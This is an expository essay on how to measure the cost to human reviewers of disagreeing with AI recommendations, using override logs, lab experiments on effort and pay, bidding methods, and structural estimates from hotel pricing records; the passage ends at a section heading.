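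Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, labelled screen recordings of experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Both studies used tools that are now old, so I would not apply the percentages to current ones. But the gap between measured times and people's own estimates is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire that asks reviewers how long their corrections take.

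### Overrides in one or two clicks

None of these logs records why a person disagreed. Asking could reveal the reason, but answering takes time, and usually only those who disagree are asked.

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record how clinicians respond to an AI's recommendations for patients with chronic illnesses. The clinician accepts, modifies or rejects each recommendation with one or two clicks. If the clinician changes a prescription, the system stores the new drug, dose, route and frequency as data rather than as a free-text note. If the clinician rejects a recommendation, the system links the rejection to whatever the clinician does next for that patient, so nobody has to type in the alternative. The system later adds results such as blood pressure after 30 days.

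They warn that even ten seconds of structured input would create "intolerable friction". They roughly estimate that a clinician with 200 such patients sees 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At 500 a week, a clinician who overrides half of them and fills in a ten-second form each time spends about 42 minutes a week on forms, while a colleague who accepts everything spends none. Because the form adds to the effort of correcting the system, measuring disagreement discourages it, and the override rate will then fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the recommendations.

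The proposal comes from a company that works in this market and has not yet reported tests of it. But its classification of overrides is useful because it shows that clinicians have many reasons to override a recommendation besides disagreeing with it. A clinician may judge the same facts differently, but may also know something about the patient that is missing from the chart, or work under clinic rules that require something else. Some clinicians may agree but have no time during the visit, or not feel able to carry out the advice. In one of the paper's examples, a nurse practitioner accepts the evidence for a heart drug but refers the patient to a cardiologist because he has never started anyone on that drug by himself.

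An override log would count all of these as the same event. Singh and colleagues propose that software infer the type of override from the alternative chosen, the clinician's past overrides and what the clinician's colleagues do, along with answers from a quick menu of reasons where one is available. I would treat the menu answers with some care, since a busy person may pick the first reason listed or the one that sounds most respectable.

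Later outcomes alone do not show which overrides were right either. A patient who goes into hospital after a doctor overrode the AI might have gone anyway, and doctors may override more often for the sickest patients. Singh and colleagues accept that judging overrides by outcomes requires methods that adjust for such differences between patients.

### Disagreement that leaves no trace

Some people disagree without doing anything that the software records as disagreement. *Reactive Writers* reports several examples from interviews with 19 people. Each person wrote a short statement about social media with an assistant that offered sentences whenever they paused, then watched a replay of the session and described what they had been thinking. One trained writer disliked the suggestions so much that they typed fast enough to stop them from appearing. A log of rejections would miss this dislike,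 because the writer had few suggestions to reject.

Some writers kept a suggestion's idea but changed all the words. Others disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a counterargument in their own text. A log may record the second case as "ignored", just as it would if the writer had not noticed the suggestion. A text comparison may show no overlap with the AI's words, even though the topic came from the AI.

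People can also work outside the tool. Our caseworker could copy the draft into a word processor, rewrite it there and paste it into an ordinary email, and the log would record only that she opened and closed the draft. If she copied only the customer's name and wrote the rest from memory, her letter would look unrelated to the draft even if someone compared the two. She might also stop using the tool for difficult claims, and the acceptance rate would rise because it would no longer include the cases she most often disputed.

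To catch some of this, an organisation can compare the AI's draft with what finally reached the customer, by whatever route, and count the cases in which someone opened a draft and never used it. It can also watch for a decline in use among particular people or on particular kinds of case. Giving up is harder to detect, because a reviewer who starts to look into a suspicious figure and then decides it is not worth the trouble leaves a long pause followed by an acceptance. (In a chatbot conversation, questions and objections at least leave text to count.)

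### Acceptance that is not agreement

An acceptance can be as uninformative as an override. Singh and colleagues describe an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Her acceptances look like support for the AI but contain almost no information about it. Two of the writers in *Reactive Writers* read the first few suggestions in full, liked them, and gradually began to press the tab key before reading to the end of the sentence. Another participant, who disagreed with the assistant's views throughout, accepted a few suggestions only to explore how the tool worked and how to delete them.

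The same study indicates how much time people spend evaluating suggestions even when they accept them. It includes logs from 1,291 writing sessions, some with the assistant and some without. Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds while they were not typing. The researchers calculated that people writing without AI paused often enough that the same suggestions would have been visible to them for 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of around 40 seconds to evaluating suggestions and consider it a minimum. If they are right, reading and judging the suggestions used up about two thirds of the time the AI could have saved.

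*OmniScribble*, the sketch-animation tool, recorded every acceptance, repair and request for a new attempt. Its eight users accepted 27 of 32 proposals (84%) immediately. The interviews suggest that users accepted some proposals because they matched what they had in mind, some because an unexpected movement was appealing, and some because fixing the flaws was not worth the wait, so the acceptance rate may not show how often the AI was right.

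The waiting was part of a trade-off that depended on the kind of error. Users tended to fix small, local faults by hand, such as a stroke assigned to the wrong object. They asked for a new attempt when the whole movement was wrong, for example in the wrong direction, because the correction was easy to describe and hard to draw. But a new attempt could spoil the parts that were already good. This risk is part of the burden of rejecting an output, and a log can show it only when a user asks for a new attempt and those parts get worse.

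The replay method from *Reactive Writers* takes so little work that an ordinary workplace could use it. Someone picks a few dozen acceptances from the log, replays them to the reviewer the same day and asks what she thought of each output. People may give neater reasons in hindsight than they had at the time, but the replay at least reminds them what was on the screen.

### From the log to a rate

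Researchers summarise such records with a few standard measures of reliance. The simplest is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, often called the *agreement fraction*. It counts people as relying on the AI even if they would have given the same answer without it.

To avoid this, many experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Suppose a person's first answer differs from the AI's in 40 of 100 cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in 30 of those 40 and keeps her first answer in every other case. Her agreement fraction is 90%, because 60 answers matched from the start and 30 matched after she switched. Her *switch fraction* is 30 out of 40, or 75%. For numerical estimates, the *weight of advice* is the distance she moves toward the AI's estimate divided by the distance between her first estimate and the AI's. If she first says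 40, the AI says 60 and she settles on 45, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25.

These measures reflect belief in the AI's answer more than the effort of disagreeing with it. Participants produce their own answer before they see the AI's, so accepting the AI's answer doesn't save them that work. In most jobs the AI's answer comes first, and avoiding the work is a large part of the reason to accept it. A low switch fraction in the laboratory therefore doesn't guarantee that the same person will resist wrong answers on the job.

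The rates of undercorrection and overcorrection show whether she was right to switch, which neither fraction does. But calculating them requires knowing which outputs were wrong, either from a later audit or from seeded errors.

### Minutes times wage

The easiest way to put a price on disagreeing is to multiply the reviewer's wage by the time it takes, counting only the extra time compared with accepting. In *OmniScribble*, users took a median of 36.7 seconds over a movement they accepted at once and 92.7 seconds over one they repaired or asked the AI to redo. The difference is 56 seconds, or about 47 cents at $30 an hour. The second median comes from only four movements, which were presumably also the worst ones.

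The calculation does not measure how long it would have taken to fix the flaws that people let through. If five errors would take 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 minutes to repair, and a reviewer fixes only those that take less than 5, the log will show three corrections with an average of 2 minutes. The average for all five errors is 7.2 minutes, and the two left in would have taken an average of 15. An employer who reads the log will conclude that errors are quick to correct and wonder why anyone leaves them in.

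Time measurements also omit how tiring the work is and any blame that follows. An hour of looking for small errors may be much more unpleasant than an hour of routine typing at the same wage, so people may give up more than an hour's pay to avoid it.

But multiplying time by wage can also overstate the cost of disagreeing. Some *OmniScribble* users spent short waits reconsidering their composition. One writer in *Reactive Writers* rejected a suggestion they thought was fine because they preferred to make the point in their own way. For someone like that, part of the time spent rewriting is a benefit.

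How the reviewer is paid also matters. Someone who earns a fixed amount per screen loses money with every extra minute, while a salaried clerk on a quiet afternoon loses nothing and may welcome the work. A nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may value two minutes of her time at far more than the dollar or so her employer pays for them.

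## Pricing the cost by experiment

Multiplying a wage by minutes gives a poor estimate, partly because a log contains only the corrections people chose to make. In an experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, make disagreement harder or better paid for one group, and compare how the groups respond to the same outputs. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from what the researchers changed.

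### Adding work to a correction

Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much work it took to correct an AI. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them £1.95 each to review ten emissions tables. Everyone saw the same tables, each with a figure that the AI had supposedly extracted. Half the participants could dispute a figure just by clicking "Incorrect", while the other half also had to type the right value.

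Two of the four authors, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, had already studied how survey respondents avoid answers that bring follow-up questions. Researchers can measure this by changing the order of the questions. In one version, the interviewer follows each "yes" about a purchase with questions about the price and the shop. In the other, the interviewer asks all the yes-or-no questions first, so people can't learn that "no" is quicker until they have answered them. The difference in the number of "yes" answers between the two versions shows how many the follow-up questions suppress.

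Only the last seven screens counted towards the results, because the first three belonged to a separate test in which the AI's figures were either all right or all wrong. The AI's figure was wrong on four of the seven screens and right on the other three.

People who had to type a value caught fewer of the wrong figures but also changed fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy did not drop. Accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement in the raw comparison (68% against 66%) and did not differ in a regression that adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. The raw comparison is arguably the better guide, because the typing requirement could itself affect how long people take, and adjusting for time may then remove part of its effect.

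With four wrong figures and three right ones, a rise of 1 percentage point in undercorrection lowers accuracy as much as a rise of 1⅓ points in overcorrection. Since accuracy held up, overcorrection must have fallen by more than undercorrection rose. The same changes would benefit accuracy more if the AI were more accurate. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, a 1-point rise in undercorrection and a 1⅓-point fall in overcorrection would raise accuracy by about 1.2 points.

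That extrapolation is risky, though, because much of the overcorrection probably came from a single table. Its figure was right, but recognizing that required knowing the difference between two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people handled it correctly. If the overcorrection rate was based on three correct figures including this one, as the design implies, this table alone added about 26 percentage points to the rate. It is rare in review jobs for a third of the correct outputs to be so easy to mistake for errors.

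The wrong figures also differed a great deal in how easy they were to catch.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the digits, such as two swapped | 82% |
| The right kind of figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what counts as valid | 31% |

Once a person finds an error, correcting it means filling in the box, which takes the same time for all three errors. Most of the gap between 82% and 31% must therefore come from checking, and probably from the knowledge it requires as much as the effort. A person who doesn't understand why a figure breaks the rules will accept it, even if rejecting it is easy.

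The percentages above come from the 2025 preprint. Beck and colleagues published the final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, with the same number of participants and the same main findings: people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors when they had to type. In the preprint, they describe the tendency to avoid corrections as weak and suggest that it might grow in a longer task, since ten screens leave little time to get tired of typing.

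We know that an empty box puts some people off, but we don't yet know how much they would pay to avoid it. Half of the participants in each group could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no meaningful difference to any of the measures. If it had increased corrections, we could have compared its effect with the box's to estimate a price.

### Changing the effort of checking and the reward for being right

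Money did change behaviour in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who set out the cost-benefit account of overreliance. They ran five studies with 731 people in total. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which was the true one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests, so participants had no general reason to prefer its judgement or their own.

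In a maze, picking a different exit takes no more work than picking the AI's, so the effort of disagreeing lies in checking the AI's answer. The researchers varied this effort by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares, and by giving some participants an explanation that showed the path the AI had supposedly followed. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The published effects are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. Their size suggests that they are log-odds, the usual unit for a yes-or-no outcome, and the last column of the table converts them on that assumption. (The odds are the number of wrong answers accepted for each one rejected.)

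| Comparison | Maze | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze against easy maze, no path shown | | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | about 50 times as high |
| No path against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | no clear difference |
| No path against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | no clear difference |
| No path against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 times as high |
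| Written path against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 times as high |
| Written path against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 times as high |
| 1 cent against 50 cents per right answer | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 times as high |

The comparison between written and highlighted paths is the most useful one for separating the effect of effort from the effect of a person's opinion of the AI. A written path is a list of steps, such as "left, up, right", that the participant has to trace through the maze. It contains the same information as a highlighted line and comes from the same AI, but takes far more work to use. People who got the written path accepted more wrong answers than those who got the highlighted one, and in a further analysis they did no better than people who got no explanation. A person's opinion of the AI might still change with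 the format of its explanations, but the difference in effort is a much simpler account of these results.

In the exploratory third study, the part of the path beyond an illegal wall crossing turned blue, which made mistakes obvious. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense for this task, because someone who knows the AI is wrong loses nothing by saying so and has no reason to go along with it.

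In the fourth study, each of the 114 participants did half of the mazes for 1 cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. The coefficient implies that someone who accepted half of the wrong answers at 1 cent would accept about 28% of them at 50 cents.

One reason to be careful with these results is that false explanations always contained a visible mistake, and real explanations are seldom so helpful. The task also mattered. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because the effects did not appear to be large. They think the hard version was too easy because people could skim five paragraphs for the keyword, as many participants described doing. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but they arrived at it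 after seeing the results. The maze experiments show that effort and pay can affect overreliance a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

### Why one bonus worked and the other did not

Both bonuses paid small sums for accuracy, but they gave people very different reasons to look more carefully.

| | Emissions tables | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | $0.50 for each right answer, against $0.01 |
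| Base pay | £1.95 | $4.00 |
| Most that a person could earn from the bonus | £0.75 | about $4.00 at the higher rate |
| What one more right answer earned | Nothing, unless it lifted the person into the top 10% | $0.50 |
| Whether each person worked under both conditions | No | Yes |

The bonus in the emissions task averages 7.5 pence per eligible person, or less than a penny per screen. The value of catching one more error is harder to work out, because it depends on how everyone else does. If one more catch raised a person's chance of a prize from 10% to 20%, it would be worth 7.5 pence. It would be worth almost nothing to someone well below the top tenth, but participants couldn't see how they ranked.

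Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or may have seemed out of reach. They also suggest that people may already have been doing their best at a hard task, and the detection rates give this some support. Extra pay can't teach someone an accounting rule halfway through a study, though it may persuade them to trace a long path through a maze.

The maze study also let people compare the two rates directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues intended this, because people judge a sum of money against what they think of as normal. Fifty cents probably looks more generous next to one cent than it would alone.

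These differences would all affect the result in the same direction, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. We could learn a lot from a version of the emissions task that paid 20 pence for each error caught. If people still missed the same errors, they would more likely be limited by ability. For now, the null result is weak evidence that money doesn't matter to reviewers, because the money on offer hardly depended on what they did on any one screen.

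### Choosing between less effort and more money

Researchers can offer people a direct choice between effort and money instead of inferring a price from their behaviour. In 2013, Andrew Westbrook and colleagues developed a method for this called *cognitive effort discounting*. A participant chooses between a hard task for a fixed reward and an easier one for less. The reward for the easier task goes down each time they choose it and up each time they choose the harder one. The offers close in on the point where the participant doesn't mind which task they get. The difference between the two rewards at that point is what the saved effort is worth to them.

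Suppose the hard task always pays 100 credits and the easy one starts at 50. A person who takes the easy task is offered 25 for it next time. If they refuse that, the offer rises to 37.5, and so on. Five choices narrow the payment at which the person would switch tasks to a range of about 3 credits.

Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted the method for their fifth study, with 76 people. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one, which was harder to use. In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so that difference came to roughly 2 cents per maze. Participants also valued a highlighted path about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, where it saved little effort.

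Anyone who copies the design should check the rule for adjusting offers, because the version printed in the paper does not always narrow the range. After two easy choices in a row, it lowers the offer from 50 credits to 25 and then raises it to 37.5. A person who would take the easy task however little it paid would end up near 33 credits, which looks like a willingness to give up only 67. If the software followed the printed rule, the study understated the strongest preferences.

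The credits also depended on answering correctly, so the price reflects people's chances of success as well as their effort. Suppose an explanation raises someone's chance of solving a maze from 70% to 90%. They would then earn as much on average from 78 credits with the explanation as from 100 without it, so they would give up 22 credits for it even if they found the work effortless. To isolate the effort, researchers have to measure how often people succeed under each option and subtract the part of the price that comes from the difference.

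With some changes, the same method could price the work of correcting an output. Reviewers would get a batch of outputs that they already know to be wrong, so their opinion of the AI can't affect their choices. For each output, they would choose between marking it as wrong for a lower payment and marking it and supplying the right value for a higher one. The price of supplying the right value is the extra payment that makes reviewers indifferent between the two options. A second batch, for which reviewers would write a justification instead of supplying the right value, would price the justification in the same way.

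### Bidding for an AI tool

Another approach is to ask people to name a price, but they may have reasons to misstate it. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, described in 1964, removes those reasons. The participant writes down a bid, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys at the drawn price, not at the bid. Otherwise, there is no purchase.

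The bid therefore decides whether the person buys but not what they pay. Suppose something is worth 25 cents to you. If you bid 35 and the price comes out at 30, you pay 5 cents more than it is worth to you. If you bid 15 and the price comes out at 20, you miss a bargain. Bidding exactly 25 avoids both mistakes. Economists call a method *incentive-compatible* when honest answers serve people best, as they do here.

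In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used this method with 577 people in the United States. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, depending on their group. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

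A person who assumed the observed failure rate would continue, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten and up to 25 cents after five in ten. Bids actually fell by 6 cents, not the predicted 20. Participants may have distrusted a sample of ten, disliked the gamble, or doubted their ability to write good instructions. Writing instructions also takes effort, and each bid reflects all of these factors together.

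These bids measure what people will pay to use the AI, not what it costs them to disagree with it. A translator might pay a lot for a drafting tool because its mistakes are easy to fix. Another might pay nothing for a tool that is nearly always right, but have to argue with a manager over every objection to its output once it is installed. A fall in bids shows that people have noticed the errors, but not that they will correct them.

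Researchers could apply the method to disagreement by auctioning the work of justifying a correction. A reviewer who has found an error would name the smallest fee she would accept to write the justification, and the computer would draw a fee. If the drawn fee is at least that much, she writes the justification and receives it. The wording of the offer matters because people often ask more for taking on a chore than they would pay to avoid it. In most jobs the correction is already part of the reviewer's duties, so the amount she would pay to avoid it may be more realistic.

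### Expressing a friction as a sum of money

Asking reviewers for prices interrupts their work and draws attention to what is being studied. A field experiment on pensions and savings offers a less intrusive model. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) put a price on a default at one of the largest private firms in Afghanistan. An earlier working paper on the experiment, by Callen, Blumenstock and Ghani, describes 949 employees with a new savings account linked to their salary. For some employees, the firm paid 5% of salary into the account unless they opted out, while others had to opt in to contribute.

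Employees who contributed by default were 40 percentage points more likely to save. The researchers also varied how much the employer added to each contribution, and found that a 50% match, or 50 cents from the employer for every dollar saved, would have had the same effect.

For someone earning $1,000 a month, a 5% contribution is $50 and the match would be $25 a month. Changing a savings rate is surely not $25 worth of work, let alone $25 a month. Blumenstock and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and to *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens, which can make a one-off bother now outweigh a monthly benefit. An estimate based on people's wages and the time the change takes would have missed nearly all of this effect.

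The same approach works for reviewing an AI's output. Suppose an organisation plants errors among its AI's outputs and randomly assigns reviewers to three groups. The first works as usual. The second has an extra step, such as typing a reason for every correction. The third works as usual but earns 10 cents more for each error caught. Suppose the extra step lowers the share of errors that reviewers correct by 4 percentage points, and the bonus raises it by 2.

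If 10 cents moves corrections by 2 points, it takes 20 cents to move them by 4:

Price of the step = (4 ÷ 2) × 10 cents = 20 cents

Theory gives the calculation some support. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, only the difference between the loss from an error and the cost of correcting it matters, so a 20-cent bonus per correction should offset a step that costs 20 cents. But the calculation relies on several assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

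The experiment measured the effect of a 10-cent bonus, and the calculation assumes that 20 cents would have twice the effect. This is easy to test by adding a fourth group that gets both the added step and a 20-cent bonus. If 20 cents is the right price for the added step, that group should correct as many errors as the people who work as usual.

The resulting price also reflects only people who are nearly undecided about whether to correct an error. Someone who corrects every error might find the step maddening or barely notice it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because the person's behaviour doesn't change. The price is therefore useful for predicting how many more errors the step will leave uncorrected, but not for estimating how much it annoys the staff as a whole.

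The price is also hard to estimate precisely, because it is one estimate divided by another and becomes very unstable when the effect of money is small. Suppose the 2-point effect has a standard error of 1 point. The 95% interval then runs from almost zero to almost 4 points, and the price of the step could be anything from 10 cents to about $10, even if we knew the step's own effect exactly. Halving the standard error would narrow this range to between 13 and 39 cents. If reviewers catch around 60% of errors, halving it would take about 19,000 reviews of wrong outputs in each group being compared, and more if each reviewer sees several. With a bonus like the one in the emissions task, which had no clear effect, the calculation fails because it divides by something close to zero.

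Data from the maze experiments allow a rough version of this calculation. In the fourth study, having no highlighted path raised overreliance by 2.47 on the model's scale (95% interval 1.72 to 3.36), and earning 49 cents less per right answer raised it by 0.93. The ratio of these effects makes the missing path equivalent to a pay cut of about $1.30 per right answer. Uncertainty in the effect of money is enough by itself to put the figure anywhere between 80 cents and $2.90.

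This is far more than the 2 cents that people gave up for a better explanation in the fifth study, partly because the two studies compared different things. The larger figure comes from comparing a path with no path in hard mazes, and the smaller one from comparing two kinds of path in medium mazes. People in the fifth study also couldn't give up more than 10 cents, which was the whole reward. And extra pay may be a poor substitute for a visible path in a maze of 2,500 squares, where even a keen participant can get lost. If extra pay improves accuracy only slightly, it takes a lot of money to match an aid that improves it greatly. A price from an experiment is therefore meaningful only alongside the method, stakes and task that produced it.

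### Measuring beliefs as well

The 20-cent price also assumes that reviewers are sure of their corrections. They have to complete the added step every time they dispute an output, but they earn the bonus only if the output was wrong. A 10-cent bonus is worth 7 cents to a reviewer who is 70% sure the output is wrong. If reviewers are typically that sure, the experiment measured the effect of 7 cents, and the step costs 14 cents instead of 20.

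The researchers therefore need to know what reviewers believe when they decide, which they can't infer from the AI's actual error rate or from what the instructions told reviewers. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) show why in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice. In their experiment, 377 participants saw photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21 and could revise their estimates.

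An honest answer gave participants the best chance of a $6 bonus. In the standard form of the method, the chance of winning is 1 minus the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the person was over 21 and 0 if not. A participant who believes the probability is 70% has a 79% chance of winning if they say so. If they say 100% instead, their chance falls to 70%, and if they say 50%, it falls to 75%.

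Advice from the AI changed even very confident beliefs. When participants initially put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI said "over 21". Contrary advice moved estimates that started closer to 50% by only about 8 points.

In this task, agreeing with the AI was no easier than ignoring it. Participants were reminded that they did not have to change their estimate, so the effort of disagreeing is unlikely to explain the shift. In a review job that recorded only acceptances, the same shift would be easy to mistake for an effect of that effort. It would also change the price in the example. Reviewers who are 97.5% sure of a correction value the 10-cent bonus at almost its full amount, and the step then costs 19.5 cents. If the AI's answer lowers their confidence to 68%, the step costs about 13.6 cents.

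Telling participants how accurate the AI was did little to settle their beliefs about its accuracy. Half of them learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and saw how often it was right for people over and under 21. At the end, they estimated its overall accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those told nothing, and the two groups revised their estimates in much the same way. The information made individual estimates somewhat more accurate. Still, experimenters will get the cost of disagreeing wrong if they announce an error rate and assume everyone believes it.

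Measuring beliefs would also have helped to interpret an odd result in the emissions task. Beck and colleagues expected people to trust the AI less if its first three figures were all wrong, but this had no effect on how they treated the other seven. Perhaps people noticed the errors but didn't change their behaviour, or perhaps they never noticed, since nobody told them which figures were wrong. Bids did fall in the diagram study, where participants saw every failure and then a summary of the failure rate. In the emissions task, people who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more of its wrong figures. This suggests that beliefs were affecting the results, although a general attitude is only a loose guide to what someone thinks about a particular number.

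It is safer to ask reviewers about their beliefs on a small random share of screens in every group than on every screen. The question adds effort to a decision, and someone who has just typed "40% likely to be wrong" may feel obliged to look again. Comparing behaviour on screens with and without the question can show whether asking it changes what reviewers do. If reviewers who face the added step also report more confidence in the AI, the step's price in cents will partly reflect that change in belief, not only the cost of correcting the AI.

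## Estimating the cost from records of real decisions

Few organisations can run an experiment on every step that might discourage their staff from disagreeing with an AI, but many have years of records showing when people followed, ignored or replaced its recommendations in decisions involving real money. Economists can use these records to estimate the cost of disagreeing, even though nobody stated it, by looking at how large a disagreement has to be before people act on it.

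Suppose software recommends prices for a hotel room, and the manager has to log in to change one. A price 1% away from the best one loses 2 cents of expected profit. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so a price 5% off loses 50 cents and a price 10% off loses $2. If the manager ignores every gap below 5% and fixes every gap above it, the time and trouble of changing a price must be worth about 50 cents to her. If it were worth less, she would fix smaller gaps too.

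Real managers have no such sharp limit, because the same chore is more of a burden on some days than others. Suppose the manager fixes 10% of the gaps that are 5% wide and 25% of those that are 10% wide. The cost is then below 50 cents on a tenth of occasions and below $2 on a quarter. For the other three quarters, the records show only that the cost was more than $2.

### Nine hotels and a pricing algorithm

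Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, applied this reasoning to nine family-run hotels, mostly in resorts, with about 50 rooms each. An outside company's algorithm recommends a price for each room type on each arrival date. The data contain almost 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual prices over about 14 months.

If a manager does nothing, the old price stays. She can accept a whole set of recommendations with one click, but to set a different price, she has to open another screen and type it in. Ignoring the algorithm therefore takes less effort than agreeing with it, and setting a different price takes the most.

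For their main analysis, Garcia and colleagues kept about 2 million observations in which the manager's last price had matched the recommendation, so that any later gap between the two came from new information. Managers changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the algorithm changed its recommendation about once every seven days. Managers rarely made small changes, as we would expect if every change carries a fixed cost. On any day, the chance of a price change was 0.6% if the recommendation had not moved since the last one, and about 14% if it had moved by at least 10%.

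When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. These figures are higher because they include only prices that had previously matched the recommendation. Across all observations, the rates were 67% and 86%.

The second figure in each pair is odd because managers scrutinised large recommendations less than small ones, though a recommendation to raise a price by 20% seems to deserve more scrutiny than one to raise it by 2%. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to how busy the managers were. A manager with time to spare opens the pricing page even for a small change and can work out a price of her own. When she is busy, she opens the page only for a very large change, and she copies the recommendation because she has no time to think. Large recommendations are therefore more likely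 than small ones to be handled by a busy manager.

### Two costs and seven patterns

The model behind this explanation splits the manager's effort into an attention cost, c₁, and a thinking cost, c₂. It treats the best price as the sum of three pieces of information. The algorithm knows x. The manager learns y as soon as she turns her attention to the room (the paper's example is that the chef is on leave), and she learns z only by thinking harder. Her losses, including effort, are then:

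Leave the old price: x̃² + σ_y² + σ_z²

Pay attention and copy: c₁ + (r − x̃ − y)² + σ_z²

Pay attention, think and set her own price: c₁ + c₂

Here r is the recommended change, x̃ is what the manager infers about x from it, and σ_y² and σ_z² measure how much y and z usually vary. A manager who copies avoids the thinking cost but may get the price wrong, whereas one who thinks gets it right. The model represents quiet and hectic days by making both costs rise and fall together from one occasion to the next.

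Nobody can observe c₁ or c₂, so Garcia and colleagues used *structural estimation*. They simulated managers who follow the model and adjusted the unknown quantities until the simulated records matched the real ones as closely as possible on seven features.

| Feature of the records | Hotels | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of a price change (standard deviation) | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Typical size of the recommended change, when the price changed | 6.8% | 6.7% |
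| Typical gap between the new price and the recommendation | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| How far price and recommendation moved together (square root of covariance) | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Price changes that copied the recommendation | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| The same, when the recommendation moved by more than 10% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Chance of a price change on a given day | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The model closely matches the seven features, but this is a weak test because the model has six adjustable parameters and a seventh fixed by the theory.

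The estimated median is 0.090 for the attention cost and 0.897 for the thinking cost, about ten times as much. At individual hotels, the thinking cost ranges from about 10 to nearly 70 times the attention cost. A manager incurs the attention cost whether she copies the algorithm's price or overrules it with her own, so the thinking cost is the added cost of disagreeing.

### From pricing losses to money

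These numbers are squared differences in the logarithm of the price, not dollars. An attention cost of 0.09 equals the loss from setting a price about 30% away from the right one, because 0.3 squared is 0.09. By the same arithmetic, the median thinking cost equals the loss from charging more than two and a half times the right price.

No sensible manager would pay the median attention cost, because according to the estimates, never changing a price loses only about 0.0046 on average, a twentieth as much. Managers act only on the rare occasions when attention costs far less than usual, so those are the occasions the records are informative about. On the 4% of occasions when it costs least, attention costs 0.0017 or less. That equals the loss from a price about 4% off, which is believable for a minor chore. The median depends on the bell-shaped curve that Garcia and colleagues assumed for the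 logarithm of the costs. The average, about 1.2 or 13 times the median, depends on that assumption even more.

To convert the estimates to money, we need to know how much profit a pricing error loses. In the example of the manager who ignores gaps below 5%, a price that is wrong by 10% loses $2, so one unit of squared error is worth $200. At that rate, attention costs up to about 33 cents on the cheapest 4% of occasions, and the median costs are $18 for attention and $179 for thinking. The real rate depends on how strongly bookings respond to price. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, had already estimated that response for a sample of midsized hotels, using the managers' delays, which are useful because they leave an old price in place after demand has changed.

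The conversion also depends on how long a wrong price lasts. In the model, each day's decision is independent, but a manager can fix tomorrow a price she leaves unchanged today. If a gap loses 10 cents a day for ten days, fixing it now instead of never saves a dollar, while fixing it today instead of tomorrow saves 10 cents. A manager who waits may therefore be giving up a dollar or only 10 cents.

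*Costly Price Adjustment and Automated Pricing* uses rental histories from Airbnb in New York and finds that a cost of 0.9% to 2.2% of the listed price would explain how rarely hosts change their prices. For a $200 night, that is $1.80 to $4.40.

### Why the advice may overshoot

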